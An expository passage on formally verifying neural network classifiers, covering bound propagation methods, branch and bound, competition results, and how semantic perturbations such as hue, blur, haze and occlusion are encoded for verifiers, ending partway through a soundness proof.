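# Verifying neural networks against semantic perturbations and with discontinuous activation functions

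## What does a verifier built for norm-bounded noise compute?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a trained network for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Much of the interest in verification comes from adversarial examples, which are images that look the same as the original to a person but that a classifier puts in a different class. Researchers therefore built most verifiers to check whether any small change to the pixels can alter the prediction. They have since applied the same programs to semantic perturbations, which are changes with a meaning, such as a hue shift or a rotation, and to networks whose activation functions jump from one value to another.

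For this purpose, a neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a fixed function of one variable, the activation function, to each result. The most common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The margin of the predicted class over another class is the difference between their scores, and the prediction stands as long as all these margins are positive. The verifier therefore has to show that the minimum of each margin over the whole set is above zero. With ten classes, there are nine margins to check. From here on, f stands for one such margin.

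### Sets, certificates and verdicts

The usual set of allowed inputs is an L_p ball, which contains every x whose difference from an original input x₀ has L_p norm at most a chosen radius ε. Under the L_∞ norm, each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. The L_2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L_1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. The attack set is a more general term for all inputs that the allowed perturbations can produce from one original. For norm-bounded noise, the attack set is the ball. Running the network on every member is infeasible. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, note that a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so even two possible values per pixel make 2^784 images.

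A certificate is a verifier's proof that the prediction is constant over an attack set. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, explain the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers using the minimum of f over the set. The exact minimum determines whether the property holds, but finding it is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and in practice the worst cases take time exponential in the number of neurons. An incomplete verifier instead computes a provable lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be too low, so the verifier returns "unknown".

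### Interval propagation

The sound bound that takes the least computation comes from replacing every number in the network with an interval that contains all its possible values. The lowest value of a weighted sum uses the low end of each interval with a positive weight and the high end of each interval with a negative weight. ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole computation takes little more work than running the network twice.

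A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show the weakness of this:

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.75, for x in [−1, 1].

The input set is an L_∞ ball of radius 1 around zero. For negative x, both ReLUs return zero and f equals 0.75; for positive x, f equals x + 0.75. The true minimum is therefore 0.75, and the property f > 0 holds. Interval propagation bounds ReLU(2x) within [0, 2] and ReLU(x) within [0, 1], so its lower bound on f is 0 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, which is too low to prove the property.

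The figure of −0.25 combines ReLU(2x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, and no input satisfies both. After the first layer, the intervals don't record that the two terms depend on the same x, and in a deep network such impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer.

### Linear bound propagation

Two groups published the remedy within a few months of each other, as CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*) and DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019). Both methods bound each neuron above and below by affine functions, which are weighted sums plus a constant. These bounds keep the dependence on earlier neurons that intervals discard.

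The verifier first computes a pre-activation range for every neuron, an interval [l, u] that provably contains every value z that can reach the activation function. In the first hidden layer, this range follows directly from the input set. For a deeper neuron, the verifier treats the neuron as the output of a shorter network and runs the whole procedure on that network, so it works through the layers in order.

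With the range in hand, the verifier chooses linear bounds, one line below the activation function and one above it. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is the identity on the range, and if u ≤ 0 it is zero; in both cases a single line describes it exactly. The difficult case is the unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u. There the verifier uses

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any fixed a between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), and it lies above the ReLU because the ReLU is convex. The lower line is valid because a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

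The verifier then substitutes backwards from the output to the input. The output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, the verifier replaces each activation that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is affine in the pre-activation values, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer. The verifier collects terms and repeats until only the input is left. Each replacement can only lower the expression, so the final affine function w·x + c is a lower bound on f everywhere on the set. The argument depends on the activation function only through the two lines that enclose it, and Zhang and colleagues also applied it to tanh, sigmoid and arctan.

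The ReLU has two natural lower lines, 0 and z, but Singh and colleagues keep only one per neuron and accept the loss of precision. They explain that if an expression contains p variables with positive coefficients and each has two lower bounds, substitution produces 2^p candidate expressions.

The last step is to minimise w·x + c over the ball, and Zhang and colleagues give the closed form:

minimum = w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

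The norm with index q is the dual norm of L_p. It is L_1 for L_∞ noise, L_2 for L_2 noise, and L_∞ for L_1 noise. For example, if w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, L_∞ noise can lower the value by up to 0.7 (by moving both inputs against their weights), L_2 noise by up to 0.5, and L_1 noise by up to 0.4 (by changing only the input whose weight is larger in magnitude).

Singh and colleagues work through a small network with two pixels, each in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and applies a ReLU to each, and a neuron in the next layer adds the results. Each ReLU output is at most 2, so intervals give an upper bound of 4 for the sum. The upper lines are half the pre-activation value plus 1, and adding them gives x₁ + 2, since x₂ cancels. The bound is then 3. (The true maximum is 2.)

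Whether they can prove the final property depends on the same cancellation. Bounding the two output scores separately gives [1, 5.5] for one and [0, 2] for the other, so the margin could be as low as −1. When they instead treat the difference between the scores as one more neuron and substitute back from there, a term common to both scores cancels, and the margin is at least 1. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same technique.

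Zhang and colleagues report that the whole computation takes about one minute on a single processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. To find the largest radius they can certify, they run a binary search over ε, recomputing all ranges and lines at each trial value. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their average certified L_∞ radius over 100 images was 0.00169, compared with 0.00134 for an earlier method, Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin requires the lower line to run parallel to the upper one, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of their gain to dropping that requirement.

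### Choosing the slope

The one-input example shows how much depends on the slope a. Over the set, 2x has the range [−2, 2] and x has the range [−1, 1], so both ReLUs are unstable. ReLU(2x) enters f with a plus sign, and the verifier replaces it by its lower line 2ax. ReLU(x) enters with a minus sign, and the verifier replaces it by its upper line x/2 + 1/2. Together:

f(x) ≥ 2ax − (x/2 + 1/2) + 0.75 = (2a − 1/2)x + 0.25.

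The minimum of the right-hand side over [−1, 1] is 0.25 − |2a − 1/2|. With a = 1/4, the two terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.25, which proves the property. When a = 0, the bound is −0.25, the same as the interval bound.

Zhang and colleagues set the slope a to 1 when u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Singh and colleagues minimise the same area but set a to 0 when the two options tie. The options tie on the range [−2, 2], so the two rules choose different slopes there, and neither succeeds.

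| Choice of lower line for ReLU(2x) | a | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN's rule | 1 | −1.25 |
| Parallel to the upper line (Fast-Lin) | 1/2 | −0.25 |
| DeepPoly's rule | 0 | −0.25 |
| Best slope | 1/4 | 0.25 |

Only slopes strictly between 1/8 and 3/8 give a positive bound. Minimising the area is a sensible default, but it accounts for only one neuron, and the best slope depends on the other terms that the line is added to during substitution. Linear bounds are not guaranteed to be tighter than interval bounds, as the first row shows.

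In α-CROWN, Xu and colleagues treat the slopes of all unstable neurons as free parameters and improve them by gradient ascent, taking repeated small steps in the direction that raises the lower bound. Every slope a between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the bound is sound wherever the ascent stops, and a poor optimiser only makes it looser. If the pre-activation ranges are fixed, the best slopes can only match the bound from a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which each unstable ReLU may take any value in the triangle formed by 0, z and the upper chord. In the example, the linear program also gives 0.25, attained at x = 0, where the chord permits ReLU(x) = 1/2 although the true value is 0. Xu and colleagues also optimise the slopes used to compute the intermediate ranges. Narrower ranges make smaller triangles, so the result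 can be tighter than a linear program built on the original ranges.

### Branch and bound, and exact solvers

When the bound is inconclusive, branch and bound divides the problem into parts and computes a new bound for each. The verifier may split the input set (input splitting), or it may split on an unstable neuron and consider z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately, which makes that ReLU linear in each part. The property holds if every part yields a positive bound, and it fails if any part yields a counterexample. In the example, splitting the input once at x = 0 raises the bound to the true minimum, because the network is x + 0.75 on [0, 1] and 0.75 on [−1, 0]. Input splitting works poorly when the input has thousands of dimensions, and Xu and colleagues split on ReLUs instead.

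They also found a gap in the claim that this makes a verifier complete. Suppose the search has reached the case 2x ≥ 0 and x < 0, which no input satisfies. Linear bound propagation on its own only switches the first ReLU on and the second off, then minimises the resulting expression, 2x + 0.75, over all of [−1, 1]. This gives −1.25, and there is no neuron left to split. Xu and colleagues detect such empty cases with a linear programming solver, which they call as rarely as possible.

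*Beta-CROWN* (2021) builds the split conditions into bound propagation using a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. Where 2x ≥ 0, subtracting β·2x cannot increase 2x + 0.75, so the minimum of 2x + 0.75 − 2βx over [−1, 1] is a valid lower bound for this case. Setting β = 1 raises that bound to 0.75. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the verifier therefore doesn't have to solve a linear program at each leaf of the search, and a graphics processor (GPU) can then bound thousands of subproblems at once.

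Exact verifiers can use general-purpose solvers. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), each unstable ReLU with output y gets a variable d that must be 0 or 1, along with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d and y ≤ z − l(1 − d). Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0, so the encoding is exact. If d may take fractional values, the constraints reduce to the triangle of the linear program. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) run a logical search over which ReLUs are on, and check each partial assignment for arithmetic contradictions. Both approaches are complete but can take exponential time. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which Reluplex, an early SMT verifier, took several hours on one example for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

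### Which methods lead

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers since 2020, and its organisers now run all the tools themselves on rented cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. A tool earns 10 points for each property it correctly proves or refutes and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100, so the highest possible total on the main track's 24 benchmarks is 2,400. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, won with 2344.0, followed by Vibecheck with 2278.6, PyRAT with 1813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1725.5. Vibecheck is a new tool that its developers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant. Like α,β-CROWN, it relies on optimised slopes and a GPU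 branch-and-bound solver. The organisers conclude that GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound performs best, as it did the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives that year's order as α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT.

Exact methods are now used mostly as components of other verifiers. NeuralSAT runs an SMT-style search but checks each partial assignment with the same kind of bounds as the other tools. For some smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight ranges itself and then passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

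The 2026 entries also included a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting explains only part of that difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and took part in fewer benchmarks.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every property only if it has unlimited time. One new benchmark uses six image classifiers that its proposer had trained to be easy to certify, at L_∞ radii between 1/255 and 8/255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties overall and on 14.33% of those for the hardest network. A program that implements a sound method can also give wrong answers. The organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT.

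### What the verifier has to be given

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the winning tool, defines the tool's task as showing that F(x) > 0 for all x in B, where B is a box and F is any composition of operations that the tool supports. The user therefore has to supply a description of the input set and, for each operation in F, a bound that is valid over the range of values reaching it. The set determines the final minimisation and, through the same formula, the pre-activation ranges, while the activation function appears only as a pair of lines. Certifying a different kind of perturbation requires changing the description of the set or adding operations in front of the network that turn a box into the desired images, and using a different activation function requires finding two lines that enclose it on every range that can occur.

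## How does a change of colour or lighting become a norm-ball problem?

Brightening a photograph adds the same amount to every pixel. A person sees the same scene, but the L_p distance from the original can be large because every pixel changes. A verifier built for norm-bounded noise can still handle brightness crudely, by computing the range of values each pixel can take and trying to certify the whole box formed by these ranges. The box contains every brightened image, so a certificate for it is sound, but it also contains a great many other images, which makes the certificate hard to obtain.

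A two-pixel example shows how a norm ball can overestimate the effect of a brightness shift. Suppose the margin is f = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 and the two pixels are equal in the original image, so f = 0.1. A brightness shift adds e to both pixels, and the margin becomes (x₁ + e) − (x₂ + e) + 0.1, which is 0.1 for every e. If each pixel can instead change independently by up to ε, the worst case lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε. The margin then falls to 0.1 − 2ε, so the verifier can certify only radii below 0.05.

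That worst case darkens one pixel and lightens the other, which no brightness change can do. The brightened images form a line segment that runs diagonally through the box. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, the box has 3,072 dimensions, but the segment still has one.

### A ball of parameters instead of a ball of pixels

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, avoid the box by changing the variable. They write the perturbed image as g(x, e), where x is the original image and e = (e₁, …, e_k) is a short list of parameters, such as a hue shift or a change in brightness. The attack set is everything g(x, e) can produce, and the size of a perturbation is the L_p norm of e. They then hold x fixed, write g_x(e) for the resulting function of e alone, and place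 it in front of the network. The verifier has to show that

f(g_x(e)) > 0 for all e with ‖e‖_p ≤ δ.

This is the problem from the previous section, with e in place of the image and the ball centred at zero. Mohapatra and colleagues call the method Semantify-NN. It computes g_x in new layers called semantic perturbation layers, or SP-layers, and leaves the trained network's weights unchanged. The original image's pixel values become weights and constants in the SP-layers instead of inputs, so each image needs its own SP-layers.

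Ordinary pixel noise is a special case, with one parameter per pixel and g(x, e) = x + e. With a single parameter, the L_1, L_2 and L_∞ balls are all the same interval [−δ, δ], and the last step of linear bound propagation reduces to c − δ|w|. If a parameter runs from 0 to p, as the density of haze does, the ball has centre p/2 and radius p/2.

As e ranges over its ball, g_x(e) produces exactly the images in the attack set. A proof that covers every e in the ball therefore covers exactly the intended images, and the only looseness comes from the verifier's bounds. In the two-pixel example, backward substitution gives (x₁ + e) − (x₂ + e) + 0.1, where the e terms cancel, so the verifier certifies every shift.

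However, the gain depends on the verifier. Interval propagation would store x₁ + e and x₂ + e as two separate intervals, which gives the same pixel box, so it would still stop at 0.05.

The idea of putting the perturbation in front of the network is slightly older than Semantify-NN. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) also credits a 2018 paper by Kouvaros and Lomuscio with the idea. How well this approach works depends mostly on the form of g.

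### Brightness, haze and blur

In the easiest case, g is affine in the parameters. For example, a change of brightness e_b and contrast e_c turns a pixel x into (1 + e_c)·x + e_b. This is affine in e_b and e_c because x is a known number, so a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.6 + 0.6e_c + e_b. The verifier can treat g as a layer with no activation function and multiply it into the first layer of the network, where the pre-activation ranges are then exact.

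Haze has the same form. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) models uniform haze of colour C as (1 − ε)x + εC, where ε = 0 leaves the image unchanged and ε = 1 gives a solid block of colour. It passes this equation to Marabou, an SMT-based complete verifier, as a constraint on the network's inputs. The constraint defines the same set of images as an added layer would.

They compared two small classifiers of speed-limit signs on 30 images, looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Robustness to pixel noise poorly predicted robustness to haze. One image had the same L_∞ limit of 0.002 on both networks, but the first network withstood haze up to 0.451 and the second only up to 0.225. For another image, the network with the lower L_∞ limit (0.002 compared with 0.006) tolerated more haze (0.623 compared with 0.525).

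Paterson and colleagues also ran a check that needs less computation, a binary search that applies haze at one level at a time. On the traffic signs it agreed with Marabou for all 30 images. On CIFAR-10 it failed for one image, reporting a limit of 0.365 where Marabou found a misclassification at 0.0723. The network was wrong at 0.0723, 0.1 and 0.15, right at 0.18 and 0.2, and wrong at 0.365. The search repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1, so it tried 0.5 and then 0.25. The prediction was correct at 0.25, so it tested no lower levels. A fine grid would have caught this case, but Mohapatra and colleagues point out that even a grid of a million values leaves gaps between neighbouring points.

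Sometimes a change of parameter makes a perturbation affine. DeepCert's contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) clipped to the range from 0 to 1, is not linear in ε. But before clipping it equals 0.5 + (x − 0.5)·t, where t = 1/(1 − ε), and t rises from 1 to 1/(1 − p) as ε goes from 0 to p. A verifier could therefore certify an interval of t and translate the result back to ε. Paterson and colleagues did not do this; they formally verified only haze and used testing for contrast and blur.

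Blur replaces each pixel by a weighted sum of its neighbours, an operation called convolution, and the table of weights is the kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio make every weight an affine function of a strength z between 0 and 1. At z = 0 the kernel has a single 1 in the centre and changes nothing, and at z = 1 it is the full blur. For a 3 × 3 motion blur at 45°, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3, the two neighbours on the diagonal from top right to bottom left get z/3 each, and the others get 0. The weights sum to 1 for every z, so the overall brightness stays the same. If the centre pixel is 0.9 and its two diagonal neighbours are 0.3 and 0, the blurred value is

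(1 − 2z/3)·0.9 + (z/3)·0.3 + (z/3)·0 = 0.9 − 0.5z.

In general the kernel is K = A·z + B, where A and B are fixed tables of numbers. Convolution is linear, so convolving the image I with K gives (I∗A)·z + I∗B. All the weights of the new layer therefore come from two ordinary convolutions, I∗A and I∗B, done once per image.

Brückner and Lomuscio tested this on a ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, using 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. When z could go up to 0.2, they certified between 44 and 47 of the 50 images for every kernel type and size. The results over the full range of z varied much more:

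| Perturbation, z from 0 to 1 | 3 × 3 kernel | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 46 | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| Motion blur at 45° | 40 | 26 | 21 | 17 |
| Box blur (equal weights) | 32 | 22 | 14 | 10 |

The verifier found a counterexample for every image missing from these counts. None of the 6,000 ResNet18 queries timed out, which is remarkable for a network of that size. The search space is a single interval, so input splitting works well.

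They also ran an earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which lets each pixel vary independently between the smallest and largest value in its neighbourhood. It certified no image on any of the four benchmarks, even with 3 × 3 kernels. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the older one has to prove robustness to every kernel with weights between 0 and 1 at once. But the older method also uses the pixel box from the start of this section, and most of its runs ended in a counterexample that may not be a blurred image.

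Linearity limits the images these kernels can produce. The result is always (1 − z) times the original plus z times the fully blurred image. At half strength, this is an equal mix of the sharp and blurred images, which differs somewhat from what a shorter camera movement would record. More physically realistic models are usually nonlinear. In a Gaussian blur, for example, the weights depend on the width of the blur through an exponential.

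*veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of an industrial wildfire detector, ran into this problem with a blur formula from the sensor's manufacturer. The formula has four parameters (two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target) and uses operations that the verifiers could not handle. The developers trained a small network to approximate the formula and placed it in front of the detector. They judge its error negligible compared with the sensor's own noise, but this judgement is not part of the proof, which covers the images that the small network produces.

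A single query can also combine different kinds of parameters. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, a conference paper from 2026, combines convolutional distortions with independent noise on each pixel. In an evaluation with 14,340 instances, this combination revealed substantially more adversarial examples in networks that earlier methods had rated highly robust. However, the noise adds one parameter per pixel, so the query no longer has the low dimension that made blur alone easy to decide.

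### Parameters with finitely many values

The strength of a blur is continuous, but the size of its kernel is a whole number. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) uses this to verify networks against blur without any bounds. On an image whose shorter side has S pixels, a square kernel can have S − 1 sizes, from 2 × 2 to S × S, and each size gives one blurred image. A 32 × 32 picture therefore has 31 blurred versions, and running the network on all of them shows whether it is robust to these blurs on that picture.

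Mohapatra and colleagues also use enumeration for two more perturbations. Translation by whole pixels has two parameters, the horizontal and vertical shift. Occlusion by a square patch has three, the two coordinates of its corner and its side length. Enumerating them took less than 1.4 seconds on average for every network in their tests. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average certified shift was 3.25 pixels long. Enumeration is sound and complete, but the counts multiply when perturbations are combined. A 32 × 32 image has about a thousand shifts and about 33,000 combinations of patch position and size, so combining the two gives about 34 million images.

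A real sticker on a traffic sign doesn't line up with the pixel grid. Its position can be any real number, so the possible positions can't be enumerated. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) therefore encodes the patch as layers of ReLUs. Let the patch start at row a and cover w rows. The first layer computes ReLU(a − i), which is how far row i lies before the patch, and ReLU(i − a − w + 1), which is how far it lies after the patch. The second layer subtracts both from 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 for a fully covered row, 0 for an uncovered row and a fraction for a partly covered one. Columns work the same way. The third layer combines the row and column values into a covering factor for each pixel, s = ReLU(row + column − 1), and the fourth moves the pixel from x towards the patch colour μ by computing x + s(μ − x).

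Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a 2 × 2 image whose rows are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.72) and a one-pixel black patch. If the patch sits at row 1, column 2, the value 0.6 becomes 0. If it sits at row 1.5, column 2, it covers half of each pixel in the second column, and their values become 0.3 and 0.36.

The rule for combining rows and columns can make a patch disappear. If the one-pixel patch sits at row 1.5 and column 1.5, both factors are 0.5 and s is ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, although a real patch there would cover a quarter of each of the four pixels. The definition of occlusion in *OccRob* also gives zero, so the layers implement it faithfully, but the definition underestimates occlusion at a patch's corners.

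When it used Marabou as its verifier and split the range of positions into pieces, OccRob was up to 30 times faster than translating the problem directly into SMT constraints, an approach that timed out on the largest networks. In another test, every covered pixel could change by its own amount, up to a limit. On an MNIST network with 600 ReLUs, Guo and colleagues proved 28 of 30 images robust to 2 × 2 patches with changes up to 0.05, but only 8 robust to 5 × 5 patches with changes up to 0.4.

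### Clipping and hue as sums of ReLUs

Brightness needs a small piece of the same machinery, because a pixel can't be brighter than white or darker than black. With pixel values between 0 and 1, image software clips a value v to min(max(v, 0), 1). Mohapatra and colleagues write this as

clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

When v is below 0, both terms are zero. When v is between 0 and 1, only the first term is active, and it equals v. When v is above 1, the result is v − (v − 1) = 1. Setting v = (1 + e_c)·x + e_b gives the complete layer for brightness and contrast.

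Clipping loosens the bounds only for pixels that the brightness change can push outside [0, 1]. If brightness can change by up to 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so both of its ReLUs are stable and the linear bounds are exact. For a pixel of 0.95, v can reach 1.05, so ReLU(v − 1) is unstable. MNIST images are mostly pure black background, so nearly every pixel has an unstable ReLU if brightness can decrease as well as increase.

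Mohapatra and colleagues describe each pixel's colour by its hue, saturation and lightness. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, which they measure from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60°. Saturation is the intensity of the colour, and lightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Let m be the smallest of the pixel's red, green and blue values, and d the difference between the largest and the smallest. A hue shift does not change m or d. It sets each channel to m + d·φ(h′), where h′ is the new hue and φ is a function with values between 0 and 1 that differs by channel.

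For red, φ starts at 1, falls to 0 between h′ = 1 and h′ = 2, stays there until 4, and climbs back to 1 at 5. A function made of straight pieces is easy to build from shifted ReLUs, because adding ReLU(h′ − k) raises the slope by 1 from k onwards, and subtracting it lowers the slope by 1. The slope for red has to change by −1 at 1, by +1 at 2 and at 4, and by −1 at 5. The other channels follow in the same way:

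φ_R = 1 − ReLU(h′ − 1) + ReLU(h′ − 2) + ReLU(h′ − 4) − ReLU(h′ − 5)

φ_G = ReLU(h′) − ReLU(h′ − 1) − ReLU(h′ − 3) + ReLU(h′ − 4)

φ_B = ReLU(h′ − 2) − ReLU(h′ − 3) − ReLU(h′ − 5) + ReLU(h′ − 6)

At h′ = 4.5, for instance, φ_R is 1 − 3.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The formulas give the expected colours around the wheel:

| h′ | Angle | φ_R | φ_G | φ_B | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | red |
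| 0.5 | 30° | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | orange |
| 1.5 | 90° | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | yellow-green |
| 3.5 | 210° | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | sky blue |
| 4.5 | 270° | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | violet |

An orange-brown pixel with red, green and blue values (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) has m = 0.2, d = 0.6 and a hue of 1/3, or 20°. Shifting the hue by one unit moves it to 4/3, where φ is (2/3, 1, 0), and the pixel becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), a yellowish green. Its green value has changed by 0.4, which is very large for norm-bounded noise. A grey pixel has d = 0, so the shift does not change it.

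All pixels share the one parameter, the hue shift, and differ only in their starting hues. The slopes change only at whole numbers, so if the shift is less than half a unit either way, each pixel has at most one unstable ReLU. (The formulas hold for h′ from 0 to 6. Where the wheel closes, h′ jumps from 6 back to 0, and the next section takes up that jump.)

### Saturation, lightness and a misprint

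Saturation is even simpler because the change is affine apart from clipping. With the lightness l and the original saturation s fixed, a channel with original value R becomes l + ((R − l)/s)·clip(s′), where s′ is the new saturation.

Changing the lightness to l′ gives

((R − l)/(1 − |2l − 1|))·φ₁(l′) + clip(l′), where φ₁(l′) = 1 − |2·clip(l′) − 1|.

The function φ₁ is a tent: it is 0 at black, rises to 1 at l′ = 1/2, and returns to 0 at white. Mohapatra and colleagues define it correctly, but the ReLU form they print next to the definition is 1 − ReLU(2l′) + 2·ReLU(2l′ − 1) − ReLU(2l′ − 2). This equals 1 at l′ = 0, 0 at l′ = 1/2 and 1 at l′ = 1, so it is |2l′ − 1|, the tent upside down. The correct form is

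φ₁(l′) = ReLU(2l′) − 2·ReLU(2l′ − 1) + ReLU(2l′ − 2).

For example, the pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) has a lightness of 0.5, so with no perturbation its red channel should be 0.3·1 + 0.5 = 0.8. The printed form gives 0.3·0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the same for green and blue, so the pixel turns grey with no change in lightness. A verifier would not detect this error and would produce a valid proof about the wrong images. Setting the parameters to zero and checking that the layer returns the original image is an easy way to catch it.

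The error is probably only in the printed formula. In the experiments, the average certified lightness changes after splitting came within 10% of the smallest changes that fooled the networks, which would be unlikely if the layer had first turned mid-tone pixels grey.

Mohapatra and colleagues vary hue, saturation and lightness one at a time. Varying hue and saturation together would be harder because d, which depends on the saturation, multiplies a function of the hue. The layer would then contain a product of two unknowns, which sums of ReLUs cannot express exactly.

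### How much the colour layers gain

Mohapatra and colleagues measured the largest change they could certify in each colour parameter, averaged over 200 random test images. They tested fully connected and convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, using the verifiers CROWN and CNN-Cert, a related method for convolutional networks. They chose a random target class for each image, and the certificate rules out only a change of prediction to that class, so it is weaker than a proof that the prediction stays constant.

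The baselines for the new layers are two versions of the pixel box. Both work out how far the colour change can move each pixel and pass the result to the verifier as L_∞ noise. The naive version uses the same radius for every pixel, while the weighted version gives each pixel its own. This matters for hue, because a hue change moves strongly coloured pixels a long way and grey ones not at all. An attack provides an upper limit by trying a grid of parameter values and recording the smallest one that changes the prediction to the target.

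The results for a CIFAR-10 network with six fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons were:

| Perturbation | Naive box | Weighted box | SP-layer | SP-layer with splitting | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (1 unit = 60°) | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The certified hue shift is 0.2° with the naive box, 1.7° with the weighted box, 21° with the layer and 58° with splitting, while the attack needed 87°. A shift of 1.7° is too small to notice, whereas one of 58° turns red almost into yellow. All these columns use the same verifier and network, so the gain over the box comes from describing the attack set differently and from splitting it.

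The layer alone improves on the weighted box by a factor of about 12 for hue, 25 for saturation and 47 for lightness. The lightness factor could be anywhere from about 30 to 90, because its baseline of 0.001 has only one significant digit. Splitting then multiplies the hue bound by 2.8 and the lightness bound by 5.2, and is computationally feasible because there is only one parameter to divide. An example command in the code release, *Semantify-NN* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020), uses pieces of 0.2 hue units, so 15 pieces cover half the colour wheel.

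Mohapatra and colleagues incorrectly give the improvement for hue with splitting as 51 times, when 0.974 is only about 35 times 0.028. They seem to have used the attack's value of 1.456 instead of 0.974, since 1.456/0.028 is 52 and most of their improvement figures are the ratio minus one.

The certified values for saturation and lightness are more than 90% of the attack's, so better bounds could raise them only slightly. For hue on this network, the certified value is 67% of the attack's (0.974 against 1.456), and the results don't show whether the bounds are still loose or the grid missed a smaller shift that works. The gap is much narrower on the traffic-sign network, where the certified hue shift averages 2.310 and the attack's averages 2.388.

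## Does an activation function have to be continuous or differentiable?

The SP-layers for brightness, saturation and hue are made of ReLUs. A ReLU is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, and it is differentiable except at zero, meaning that the graph has a definite slope at every other point. Mohapatra and colleagues make the much broader claim that the function g in an SP-layer can be arbitrarily complicated, because norm-based verifiers require only linear bounds for the activation functions and "do not need them to be continuous or differentiable".

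The claim matters because jumps are common in image processing. Software rounds brightness to whole levels and compares pixels with thresholds, and a hue angle returns to zero after a full turn. The claim is correct about soundness, and the proof is short, but it doesn't hold for every verifier. A sound bound on a jump can also be too loose to be useful.

### Soundness, layer by layer

Let σ be the activation function and z the pre-activation value that enters it. The proof shows, layer by layer, that for every input x in the set, each neuron's z lies in the range [l, u] that the verifier computed for it.

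In the first hidden layer, z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The verifier computes the exact minimum and maximum of this sum over the set, so the range is correct.

Now suppose that the ranges are correct up to layer k. Fix one input x and run the network on it. Each value z that occurs in these layers is a single number inside its range, and the two lines chosen for that range satisfy

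αz + β ≤ σ(z) ≤ α′z + β′.

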